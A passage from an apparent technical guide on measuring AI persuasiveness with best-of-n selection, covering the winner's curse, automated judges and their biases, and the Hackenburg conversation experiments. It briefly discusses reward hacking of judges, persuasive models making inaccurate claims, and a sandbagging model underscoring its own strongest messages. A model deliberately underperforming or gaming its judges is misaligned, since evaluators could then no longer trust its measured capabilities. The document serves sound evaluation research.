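If the number of participants is fixed, saving some for the retest leaves fewer for choosing the best attempt, which can make the choice worse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated the choice of the best site in a US job-training experiment. When they chose the site using half of the data and kept the other half to estimate its effect, the chosen site's true effect was on average over 26% lower than when they chose using all the data.

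The loss can be much smaller in a message test, because only one message needs retesting. Suppose the evaluator with 10,000 participants uses 8,000 to choose among 20 messages. The winner's expected true lead falls from 1.39 to 1.32 pp. The evaluator then splits the other 2,000 people equally between the winner and a control group, which gives an estimate of the winner's effect with a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 pp. This is precise enough to show that a message moves people by about 8 pp, but not that it is 1.3 pp better than the average message. Halving the margin would take 8,000 people in the retest.

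A disappointing retest isn't always due to the winner's curse. In the job-training experiment, 12 of the 13 sites had little effect, but a centre in San Jose raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the US Department of Labor tried to copy the programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the effects at the new sites really were different, perhaps because San Jose had unusually close ties with local employers. In simulations based on the experiment, the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, but San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that their main corrections for the winner's curse changed its estimate by at most $3. An evaluator who wants to remove only the winner's curse should retest in the same population, with the same questions. Retesting in another country also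 tests whether the effect holds there.

### Correcting the score without new participants

An evaluator can also estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. The usual method is to shrink every score towards the average, in four steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the messages' scores.
2. Subtract the variance expected from sampling error alone. What remains is an estimate of the variance of the true effects.
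3. Divide this remainder by the total variance. The result is the share of a message's lead that is likely to be real.
4. Multiply each message's lead over the average by that share.

In the bus-fare test with 25 readers per message, the total variance is 17, of which 16 is sampling error. Real differences between messages therefore account for only 1/17 of the variance, which reduces the winner's apparent lead of 10.3 pp to an estimated 0.6 pp. With 400 readers per message, they account for half, and an apparent lead of 3.5 pp is reduced to an estimated 1.8 pp.

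Shrinking can change the ranking, and therefore the winner, only if messages have different numbers of readers. For example, a lead of 5 pp over the average with 50 readers shrinks to 0.6 pp, while a lead of 3 pp with 400 readers shrinks to 1.5 pp, so the second message is the better choice.

Shrinking works badly when the evaluator doesn't know the spread of the true effects, and a noisy test estimates that spread poorly. With 100 messages and 25 readers per message, the estimated variance of the true effects has a standard error of about 2.4, when the true variance is 1. The data would be compatible with no differences between messages or with a spread of over 2 pp. With 400 readers per message, the standard error is about 0.3, which is small enough for the estimate to be useful. A very small test therefore needs an estimate of the spread from elsewhere, such as an earlier test of similar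 messages.

The standard version also assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution. In an application to US neighbourhoods, Andrews and colleagues found that intervals based on this assumption, which should have contained the true value about 95% of the time, did so between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area. In a persuasion test, the danger is that shrinking hides a rare message that works far better than the rest. If a message scores 15 pp above average with 25 readers, shrinking reduces its lead to 0.9 pp. But an ordinary batch of 100 messages has only about a 1.4% chance of producing a score that high, so the evaluator should retest the message before dismissing it.

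Andrews and colleagues offer corrections that don't assume anything about how true effects are distributed. One of them accounts for the winner having beaten the runner-up by treating the winning score as a draw from a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true effect for which such a draw would be equally likely to land above or below the observed score. The correction is tiny when the winner is far ahead, because the cut removes almost nothing, but when the two scores are close, the corrected estimate can drop a long way and becomes very uncertain.

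For most purposes they recommend a hybrid, which first estimates a wide range that almost certainly contains the winner's true effect and then uses that range to limit the correction. They applied both methods to the choice of neighbourhoods with good prospects for children in 50 US areas. The average advantage of the chosen neighbourhoods, measured in percentiles of adult income, was 12.3 points without correction, 10.3 with the hybrid and 8.2 with the stricter method. The confidence intervals were on average 1.1, 3.6 and 21.5 points wide, respectively. With messages as closely matched as the bus-fare ones, the stricter interval could easily be too wide to support any conclusion, and a retest would be more informative.

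Shrinking mattered when Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether any individual human had matched the AI systems in their 2026 experiments. They had 318 estimates for human persuaders, many based on only about eight conversations each. After shrinking, the best human estimate was 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for AI. Without shrinking, three people appeared to beat AI at the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 16 would be expected to do so by luck even if all the humans had been exactly as persuasive as AI, so these three results are not evidence that anyone matched it.

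### Dropping weak messages early

Giving every message the same number of readers wastes many readers on messages that are already clearly behind. An adaptive test works in rounds instead. The evaluator shows each message to a few readers, drops the lowest-scoring messages, and divides the next group of readers among the rest.

Suppose 100 bus-fare messages get 50 readers each in the first round, and the ten with the highest scores get another 500 each in the second. This uses 10,000 people, as before. If the evaluator picks the winner by combined score, the winner's expected true lead is about 1.65 pp, compared with 1.4 pp for the best single-round test and 1.1 pp for a single round with all 100 messages. Further rounds could increase the lead slightly.

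The method works especially well for finding rare, strong messages, because the first round only has to avoid discarding them. If an evaluator shows 1,000 messages to ten people each and keeps the top 5%, a message that is truly 15 percentage points above average has about a three-in-four chance of surviving. It probably won't come first in that round, because the luckiest ordinary message will score about 21 points above average, but a second round with a few hundred readers per message would easily tell the two apart.

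Before their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues ran an adaptive test of human persuaders. In a four-round tournament over three weeks, 1,154 members of the public competed to persuade others, and the most persuasive advanced from each round. The tournament took 9,475 conversations with 2,634 participants. In the main experiment, 87 of the top performers moved new participants' attitudes by 7.2 pp, compared with 4.7 pp for persuaders chosen without a tournament. Because the 7.2 pp estimate came from new conversations, luck in the tournament did not inflate it.

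Selection probably didn't account for all of the 2.5 pp difference. The tournament group had also practised for about three hours and had higher pay and larger prizes. The researchers estimated a typical spread of about 0.7 pp between individuals within the groups of human persuaders. If the spread among the original competitors was similar, even a perfect choice of the top tenth would have gained only about 1.2 pp.

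The rounds of an adaptive test take place at different times, so a news story about bus fares could raise the scores in one of them. The evaluator should therefore compare messages only within a round or include a control group in each. The evaluator also needs to record each message's chance of being shown. In 11 of the campaign experiments, the testing company added or removed an ad partway through and automatically changed the proportions of people shown each ad. Hewitt and colleagues could not easily reconstruct the probabilities, so they discarded the data collected after each change.

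The winner's curse also remains. In the two-round example, the winner appears about 2.9 percentage points above average in the combined data, but its true lead is 1.65 points, so it still needs a retest.

### A conversation happens only once

All of these methods rely on showing the same message to many people. Each reader provides another noisy measurement of the same true effect, and the noise averages out. A conversation can't be repeated this way because the participant writes part of it. The next person will raise different objections, so the model will give different answers. Showing the transcript to new people would measure the effect of reading someone else's conversation.

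Each conversation therefore yields one measurement, which includes all 20 points of individual variation. Suppose an evaluator holds 100 conversations and picks the one with the highest final rating, adjusted for the participant's starting view. If the spread of true effects is 1 pp, that rating will be about 50 points above average, as far as the scale allows, but the conversation's true effect will be only about 0.1 pp above average. If the spread is 3 pp, the true effect will still be only 1.1 pp above average. The evaluator has mostly found a participant who was ready to change their mind.

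This is a serious limitation, because models are more persuasive in conversation. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a message by the same model. Even a statistically sound best-of-n test of messages can therefore leave out the format in which the model is most persuasive.

An evaluator can instead score something that stays the same across conversations, such as the opening message or the whole set-up (the model, its instructions and any rule for choosing replies), and compare the average outcomes of different versions. The tournament did this for whole set-ups with people, ranking each persuader by its average result over several conversations. These averages can't identify the best single conversation. To select individual replies during a conversation, an evaluator has to use a judge, because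 a participant can't react to 12 versions of the same reply.

### Costs and limits on exposure

Hewitt and colleagues obtained a figure of $2.50 per person from practitioners. At that price, the test with 25 readers per message costs $6,250 and the one with 400 costs $100,000. Prices will differ for other groups and longer tasks. Conversations take longer, with a median of 14 minutes in the first of the 2026 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary human persuaders £12 an hour. At that rate, paying the person being persuaded would cost £2.80 per conversation, excluding platform fees and the time for questions before and after. Paying the 73,600 people needed to show failure on 16 tasks at 99% confidence would then cost about £206,000.

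An evaluator could save money by having an automated judge cut 1,000 drafts to 20 before anyone reads them, but the judge's errors would then affect the results.

Besides costing money, a test that works will change some people's minds, and the change may last. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. A slight shift in someone's opinion of bus fares does little harm, but the same shift in their willingness to vaccinate a child or send money to a stranger would be much harder to justify.

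Selection makes this worse because researchers show the messages with the largest effects to more people. In the two-round test, over half of the participants read one of the ten messages that did best in the first round. Some of those messages may have done well because they were false. The methods that made models more persuasive in 2025 also made them less accurate, and participants can't easily notice. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

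With fixed messages, an evaluator can check the facts and remove abusive content before anyone sees them. In a live conversation the model writes its claims as it goes, so unless something filters each reply, false claims can only be corrected afterwards. Explaining the experiment to participants at the end is a sensible minimum. The explanation should name the specific claims that were false, because after a general warning people still have to guess which ones to disregard.

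These protections also change what the test measures. If the evaluator removes every message that lies or threatens, the test finds the strongest acceptable message, but a malicious user would not apply that filter. If participants learn in advance that a machine will try to manipulate them, they may be more guarded than its real targets. An evaluator also can't reasonably let a model try to talk participants into harming themselves. For the most dangerous kinds of manipulation, the evaluator has to use a milder topic, a role-play or a simulated person, and then argue that the result applies to the real case.

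## Scoring attempts with automated judges: what the selection favours

An automated judge needs no participants, so an evaluator can score 1,000 messages about bus fares almost as easily as ten. But selection favours whatever raises the judge's score, which may not be what changes people's minds.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a language model that scores each message for persuasiveness, say from 0 to 100, or picks the more persuasive of two messages. Its judgments are predictions of what people would call persuasive, which can differ from what would persuade them.

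A simulated reader is a language model instructed to play a person with particular views. It rates the policy as that person would, both with and without reading the message, and the evaluator compares the two ratings. The result is in percentage points, like that of a real experiment, but it depends entirely on the model's predictions of how people respond.

A reward model, such as the one Hackenburg and colleagues used to choose replies in 2025, is trained directly on the attitude change measured in past experiments, so its main weakness is its data. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that a reward model's accuracy on other models' outputs may be a misleading guide to its accuracy on the model it has to score. An evaluator testing a new model faces this problem because the past experiments used older models.

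### How well judges predict people

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds publicly credit the reply responsible. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used these credits to test eight language models as simulated readers. The test used 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts, each pair made up of a reply that had changed the poster's view and a reply to the same post that had not. The models were given one reply at a time and asked to answer, as the poster, whether it had changed their view.

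The eight models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some were too easily persuaded and others too stubborn. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, while GLM-4.7 accepted only about a third. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer replies, and Gemini gave the same answer in both roles only 41% of the time.

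Chen and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. These values can't be used in the gain formula as r, the correlation between scores and true effects. Best-of-n uses only a judge's ranking of the replies, but kappa compares yes-or-no verdicts, so a judge that gives too many yes verdicts gets a low kappa even if it ranks the replies well.

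Each human verdict is also one person's reaction, so it is weak evidence of a reply's average effect. Suppose the true effects of the bus-fare messages have a spread of 1 percentage point, and individual ratings vary by 20 points. Even a judge given every message's true effect would reach a kappa of only about 0.03 when predicting whether individual readers would finish above or below the middle rating. The maximum kappa should be higher for ChangeMyView replies, which come from many writers and probably differ much more than messages from one prompt.

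If we assume that the verdicts reflect normally distributed scores, the kappas correspond to correlations of roughly 0.12 to 0.28 with a single poster's reaction. The correlation with average effects is probably higher, but we can't tell from the study by how much. Some labels are also doubtful, since a reply that counts as unsuccessful may have persuaded the poster later in the exchange.

A model's judgments can match people's more closely when researchers ask which of two arguments is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a 2026 paper on generating arguments, a language model picked the same argument as the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while pairs of raters agreed only 56% of the time. When the researchers set one rater aside, the model agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as that person did in 84% of comparisons. Its choices correlated at 0.49 with the share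 of people who preferred each argument. A model may therefore predict a group's opinion better than one human rater.

Experts also disagree with one another. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared legal arguments written by different models and agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest, but neither graduate did. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites a finding by Durmus and colleagues (2024) that models' scores did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness. All of these comparisons concern opinions about arguments, and someone can call an argument persuasive without changing their own view.

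Comparing simulated attitudes with those already measured in experiments gives a more direct test. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries, collected in an experiment that tested 11 ways to change climate attitudes and behaviour. Three small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini, simulated each participant's answers. Their estimates of the average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points, about twice the error of simple regressions fitted to human data. A prompt that led the models through a psychological theory reduced the error to 5.4 to 5.8 points.

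Errors this large far exceed the likely differences between bus-fare messages. They wouldn't change which message scored highest, though, if they were the same for every message. Li and Ji cite earlier work in which simulations ranked effects correctly but exaggerated their size. A simulated reader like that could choose messages well, although the evaluator shouldn't report its percentage-point estimates.

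Simulated judges are a greater concern when the evaluator is interested in behaviour. Among the human participants, belief in climate change and climate-friendly action were only weakly correlated (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and the theory-based prompt raised it to 0.75. A simulated reader may therefore choose the message that best changes attitudes when the evaluator wants the one that raises the most donations.

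### What a weak judge adds

If a judge's scores correlate with true effects at r = 0.2, the message it ranks highest out of 100 should beat the average message by 0.2 × 2.51, or 0.50 standard deviations. With 1,000 messages, the gain rises only to 0.65. A perfect scorer would gain 0.56 by choosing between two messages.

Such a judge can still be worth using. If the spread is 1 pp, the judge ranks messages about as well as a test with 17 readers per message, which would take 1,700 people for 100 messages. If the spread is 3 pp, a test with only two readers per message would match the judge.

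The relevant r is the correlation among messages on the same policy. Some policies are easier to argue for than others, and a judge that scores messages about the easier ones higher will look accurate in a test covering 50 policies, but this doesn't help it choose among 100 messages about bus fares.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this difference on general chatbot answers. Five judges each chose one of four answers to each of about 500 prompts, and Landesberg compared their choices with reference scores supplied with the data. The last column of the table shows what share of the possible improvement over a random choice each judge achieved.

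| Judge | Correlation across all prompts | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The share of the gain is close to the correlation within a prompt, as the formula predicts. The correlation across all prompts is higher for every judge, so an evaluator who relied on it would overestimate that share.

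Most of these answers came from different models or instructions. Landesberg also ran a pilot with 24 prompts in which the judge chose among repeated samples from one model, as in a best-of-n test. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot is too small for a firm estimate, though it makes sense that similar answers are harder to rank.

Ties are part of the problem. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and scored two-thirds of the pairs it had to rank as ties. A judge that used so few scores would probably put several of the 100 bus-fare messages in joint first place, leaving the evaluator to choose among them at random.

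Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61% in a test on pairs. But when Landesberg compared all four answers with each other under a fixed computing budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring. Covering every pair among 100 messages would take 4,950 comparisons.

### What judges reward

Automated judges are known to favour longer text, but this isn't always a mistake. On ChangeMyView, longer replies were more likely to persuade both the posters and the models. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that people and GPT-4 both favoured longer chatbot answers, GPT-4 usually more strongly. The bus-fare evaluator avoids much of this problem by asking for 200 words every time.

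Formatting is harder to defend as a sign of persuasiveness. Zhang and colleagues took answers with a feature such as bold text, made copies without it, and asked judges to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 90% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%. They also found cases where bold text led GPT-4 to prefer an answer with worse content.

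Reward models can learn a bias towards a particular format from very little data. Zhang and colleagues added examples that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the original training data, and a reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Persuasion data could have a similar flaw if, for example, a few very successful messages happened to use bullet points.

Formatting may influence newer judges less when they assess persuasion. Chen and colleagues found that formatting had about the same small association with the models' verdicts as with the posters' own decisions. Their models included GPT-5.5, whereas the strongest judge in the 2024 study was GPT-4 Turbo.

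The evidence on whether automated judges favour a confident style is mixed. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with an affirmative tone 89% of the time. On ChangeMyView, however, definite words such as "certainly" made a reply more likely to persuade the posters but had no clear effect on the models. The models accepted 49% of replies that combined an emotional appeal with the writer's experience or authority, while the posters accepted 43%.

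The models undervalued purely emotional replies, accepting 24% of them when 42% had succeeded. Only about 60 replies fell into this group, so the gap is uncertain. The evidence on novelty is better. Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that were not in their post, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the post. A judge with these biases might well choose the bus-fare message with youth employment figures over the one about an apprentice in a village with no station, even if the apprentice's story persuades more people.

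A judge's scores can rise because attempts better match what it favours, even if the result that matters does not improve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that had to find defects and explain them. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. Best-of-n can raise scores in this way without a new prompt, because among 100 messages a few will use wording the judge favours by chance.

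### Selecting harder on a flawed score

A weak judge usually makes selection less useful but not harmful. If its errors are ordinary random noise, the expected true effect of the selected attempt still rises with n, but more slowly. Over-optimisation, where the true effect stops rising or falls, happens when the judge's worst mistakes are concentrated among its highest scores.

*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), the standard reference, used one reward model as the ground truth and trained others to reproduce its preferences. As selection on the trained models' scores became stronger, those scores kept rising, while the original model's score rose at first and then fell.

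For example, suppose a judge has r = 0.5 for ordinary messages, but one message in 100 contains a stock phrase that puts it at the top of the ranking without making it any more persuasive than average. If none of the sampled messages contains the phrase, the evaluator gets the usual gain. If one does, the evaluator selects it and the gain is zero. The expected true gain rises from 0.70 spreads with ten attempts to 0.76 with 20, then falls to 0.46 with 100 and almost nothing with 1,000, even though the judge's top score keeps rising.

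Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that n matters because the larger it is, the more best-of-n depends on the very top of the judge's ranking. With ten attempts, there is a 10% chance that the winner comes from the highest-scoring 1% of everything the model might write. With 100 attempts, the chance is 63%. If the judge ranks these top attempts reliably, the true effect keeps improving as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues also describe cases where the effect rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start.

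One experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Small reward models scored the answers, and a larger, established reward model's scores were treated as the true ones. In some runs the true score rose and then fell as n, the number of attempts, grew. A separate test used a score that was correct except for the top 5% of answers, whose order it reversed. From about 50 attempts onwards, a less aggressive selection rule gave a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

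Extra attempts can start to make results worse early on. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 attempts when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, a level of disagreement that also occurs in real human data. None of these experiments measured persuasion, so they can't tell us after how many attempts a judge of bus-fare messages would start to fail.

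Rare but very large errors are especially damaging. Suppose true effects follow a normal distribution and a judge's errors are unrelated to them and have a standard deviation twice the spread, which gives an r of 0.45. If the errors are also normal, the winner's expected true lead is 1.12 spreads with 100 messages and 1.45 with 1,000. If the errors have the longer upper tail of an exponential distribution, the expected lead never exceeds 0.5 spreads, however large n is, because beyond a certain point a higher score mostly means a bigger error.

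With an even heavier tail, such as a power law, the lead eventually shrinks back towards zero. The highest-scoring message is then the one the judge overrated most. Two judges with the same r can therefore behave very differently in a large test, and the average accuracy that evaluators usually report doesn't distinguish them.

### When the model judges its own attempts

Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models prefer text they have written. This preference matters less in best-of-n, because the same model writes all the messages and, as Wahi points out, adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. It does distort a comparison between models if one of them is also the judge.

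Blind spots shared by the writing model and the judge are a bigger problem. A model that underrates the persuasiveness of personal stories will probably write few of them and, when it acts as judge, give those few low scores. The selection then discards the kind of rare message that the evaluator drew extra attempts to find.

Two models may make the same mistakes as judges, whether or not they are related. On ChangeMyView, kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the pair that agreed least agreed slightly more than any model did with the posters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with classifier-like judges on written criteria. On graded criteria, the two types agreed more with each other than with the human labels. A more capable model also tended to repeat the mistakes of a less capable one from the same company.

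Success against a simulated reader is hard to interpret. Cheng and You trained small models to persuade a simulated reader, and the gains carried over to simulated readers based on other models. They also had 45 people review transcripts to judge whether the simulated reader's changes of mind were reasonable, but their review doesn't test whether the trained models became better at persuading people.

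A model that deliberately underperforms could also give its strongest messages low scores when it acts as the judge. An evaluator worried about sandbagging should at least use a judge from a different developer. Letting the model judge its own messages makes more sense for estimating what a user without a test audience could obtain, since that user might ask the model to pick its best draft.

### Regularised selection

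One way to limit over-optimisation is to rely less on the highest scores. Regularised selection subtracts a penalty from each one:

adjusted score = judge's score − β × penalty

The penalty can measure a message's length or how much it differs from the other samples, and β sets the penalty's strength. Ichihara and colleagues found that a simple length penalty did as well as more complicated methods, and sometimes better. They also give a theoretical reason why penalties help. For some penalties, maximising the adjusted score is equivalent to choosing the option that does best when the judge's errors are as unfavourable as possible within certain limits. The proof applies to a version that chooses at random with calculated probabilities, so it supports the simple formula only indirectly.

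Khalaf and colleagues instead select an attempt at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ = 0, every attempt is equally likely to be chosen, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Their method finds the best λ, or the best n, from a set of attempts that have both judge scores and true scores. In a persuasion test, the true scores would have to come from experiments on people.

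These methods are better suited to a company that wants reliably good answers than to an evaluator looking for the strongest attempt. The most persuasive message may be quite unlike the others, and a penalty for being unusual would then count against it. If the judge is sound, softer selection also gives up some of the gain, so the evaluator underestimates what the model can do.

### Combining and calibrating judges

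Averaging several judges' scores helps if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge has r = 0.2. Three judges with uncorrelated scores would have a combined r of 0.35. If their scores correlate with each other at 0.5, the combined r is only 0.24, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 0.28.

Some biases cancel out when several judges' scores are averaged. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, one judge chose the version with emojis 97% of the time and another only 15%. But six of the seven judges favoured bold text, so averaging would have left that bias in place. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tried passing uncertain cases from one judge to another. Using the cheaper language models as second judges improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with ideal rules for deciding which cases to pass on.

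Calibration uses human results to correct a judge's scores. If it only rescales them, for example by turning every 80 into a predicted 6 percentage points, the ranking stays the same and the same attempt wins. Landesberg found that this type of correction raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the share of the possible gain achieved by selection almost unchanged. Rescaling can still make the reported effect more realistic.

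Calibration improves the choice of messages only if it changes how the judge ranks them, for example by giving less credit for bold text or by training a new reward model. This requires a lot of human data. If the messages' effects have a spread of 1 pp and individual ratings vary by 20 points, it would take about 40,000 people just to distinguish a judge with r = 0.2 from one with no skill, even if each person read a different message. With a spread of 3 pp, it would take about 4,500.

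The evaluator can combine data from many policies if the analysis compares messages only within each policy. But the evaluator needs new data when the tested model starts writing differently, because the judge may make different errors on the new messages.

### Testing a judge's shortlist on people

The most practical remedy is to have the judge shortlist drafts and then test the shortlist on people. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 participants and 1,000 drafts with a spread of 1 pp. The judge picks 20 drafts, and 500 people read each one. If the judge has r = 0.2, the winner's expected true lead over the average draft is about 1.8 pp, compared with 1.4 pp if the 20 drafts were chosen at random. If the judge has r = 0.5, the expected lead is about 2.4 pp.

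Even a poor judge is of some use. Attempts that fool it with a stock phrase can take up places on the shortlist, but people choose the winner, so fooling the judge isn't enough to win. The winner's human score will still tend to be too high because it was picked for being the highest (the winner's curse), so the winner needs a retest on new people.

The shortlist doesn't protect against the opposite mistake, where the judge gives a strong message a low score. A message left off the shortlist isn't tested in the second round, so adding participants there can't recover it. The best of 1,000 drafts has only about an 8% chance of reaching a shortlist of 20 if r is 0.2, and still only 31% if r is 0.5. If the message uses an approach that the judge undervalues, such as a purely emotional appeal, its chance could be lower than in a random draw.

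An evaluator can reduce this risk by picking some drafts at random, or by picking the highest-scoring few from each of several approaches, such as stories, statistics and appeals to fairness. Both methods leave room for fewer of the judge's top-scoring drafts, and the second works only if the evaluator thinks of the right categories.

The evaluator can also test some of the rejected drafts to see what the judge missed. If people read 100 of the 980 rejects and none is strong, the evaluator can be 95% confident that strong messages make up less than 3% of the rejects, but there could still be more than 20 of these messages. Showing every reject to ten people would take 9,800 participants, nearly as many as the evaluator has for the whole test.

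## What selection added in live conversations with people

In a live conversation, a judge has to choose among candidate replies before the person sees any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method in two of their three 2025 studies and compared it with ordinary conversations, in which the model wrote and sent a single reply each turn. The difference in persuasion directly measures what best-of-n selection adds when a model talks with people.

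The judge was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations from their first study. They cut each conversation into partial versions (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on) and trained the judge to predict from each one how persuasive the full conversation would be. They also trained it to predict whether the participant would give the latest message a thumbs-up, what the participant would write next and how the participant would rate the conversation. They added these tasks to stop the judge from memorising its training data.

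After each message from a participant, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in Study 2 or 20 in Study 3, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted impact. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so the system would write about 84 or 140 replies to send seven. This is best-of-n sampling applied to one reply at a time. The persuading model itself doesn't change, although the article calls the method "reward modeling" and groups it with forms of further training.

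### The measured gain

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a political issue, a model, a prompt, and selection or no selection. The table shows how much each model changed attitudes compared with the control group. It leaves out versions of the Llama models that had extra training in persuasion.

| Model | Study | Candidates per reply | Without selection (pp) | With selection (pp) | Difference (pp) |
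|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
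| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Selection clearly made the two open-source Llama models more persuasive, adding 2.32 percentage points on average to a baseline of 7.3. The smaller Llama became 51% more persuasive, which put it about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

Selection added much less for the models that OpenAI and xAI themselves had trained. The average change was −0.08 pp in Study 2, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.80 pp in Study 3. Across both studies combined, it was 0.63 pp, on top of a baseline of 9.8 pp.

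The two studies' results are compatible. The 95% confidence interval in Study 2 runs from −1.05 to 0.88 pp, so a true gain of 0.80 pp could easily have gone undetected. Having 20 candidates instead of 12 probably made little difference, since the expected maximum rises only from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations. The differences between individual commercial models are too uncertain to rank the models by gain.

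Some participants left before giving a final rating. Among those who talked with commercial models in Study 2, 4.1% left with selection and 2.8% without it. If we assume everyone who left kept their original attitude, the combined gain falls slightly, from 0.63 to 0.56 pp.

### Why the commercial models gained less

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models may write more consistent replies, which gives the judge less variation to choose from. This is plausible because the Llama models had been trained for general chat on only 100,000 example conversations, while the commercial models had been through their developers' much more extensive training.

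The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. The supplement has a single chart of how much the judge's scores varied for each model, with no statistical test. Scores that vary little could mean that the replies are equally persuasive or that the judge can't tell them apart.

A limit on how far people can be persuaded is a less likely explanation. GPT-3.5 started at about the same level as the larger Llama but showed no measurable gain. The most persuasive commercial models also improved much more when the researchers changed the models' prompt, so participants could still be persuaded further.

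The judge may also have been worse at scoring the commercial models' replies. It was trained on conversations from Study 1, before the researchers tested GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or the newer GPT-4o. But unfamiliarity can't be the full explanation, because the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was in Study 1 and still gained almost nothing from selection. Because the judge was built from GPT-4o, it may have shared that model's blind spots.

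Whether the replies were too similar or the judge was too weak matters a lot to an evaluator. Suppose the gain builds up evenly over seven replies and the judge's scores correlate with the replies' true effects at r = 0.2. The Llama gain of 2.32 pp would then imply that the candidate replies' effects had a spread of about 1 pp, and a perfect judge would have added 11.6 pp. If r were 0.8, the spread would be only 0.25 pp and a perfect judge would have added 2.9 pp. For the commercial models in Study 3, a perfect judge would have added 4.0 pp if r were 0.2 and 1.0 pp if r were 0.8.

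We can't tell from the experiment which of these is closer to the truth, because it measured only the combined effect of the judge and the candidates. The 0.80 pp is therefore what this judge's choices among 20 replies added, and the best of those replies could have added much more.

An evaluator could learn more by randomising which candidate is sent. The system could send the judge's top-ranked candidate for a random half of the replies and a mid-ranked candidate for the rest. If the top-ranked candidates moved people much less than the judge predicted, the problem would be the judge's predictions. If the judge predicted almost no difference between the two, the evaluator would still have to check whether a different judge, or people reading the candidates, could find a difference.

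### Selection compared with other methods

A better prompt increased persuasion about as much as selection did for the Llama models, and far more than selection did for the commercial ones. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The table compares seven of them with the eighth, which was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Prompt | Difference from the basic prompt (pp) |
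|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.37 |
| Argue as in a debate | +1.26 |
| Appeal to what others think | +0.04 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 |
| Listen first, then persuade | −1.53 |

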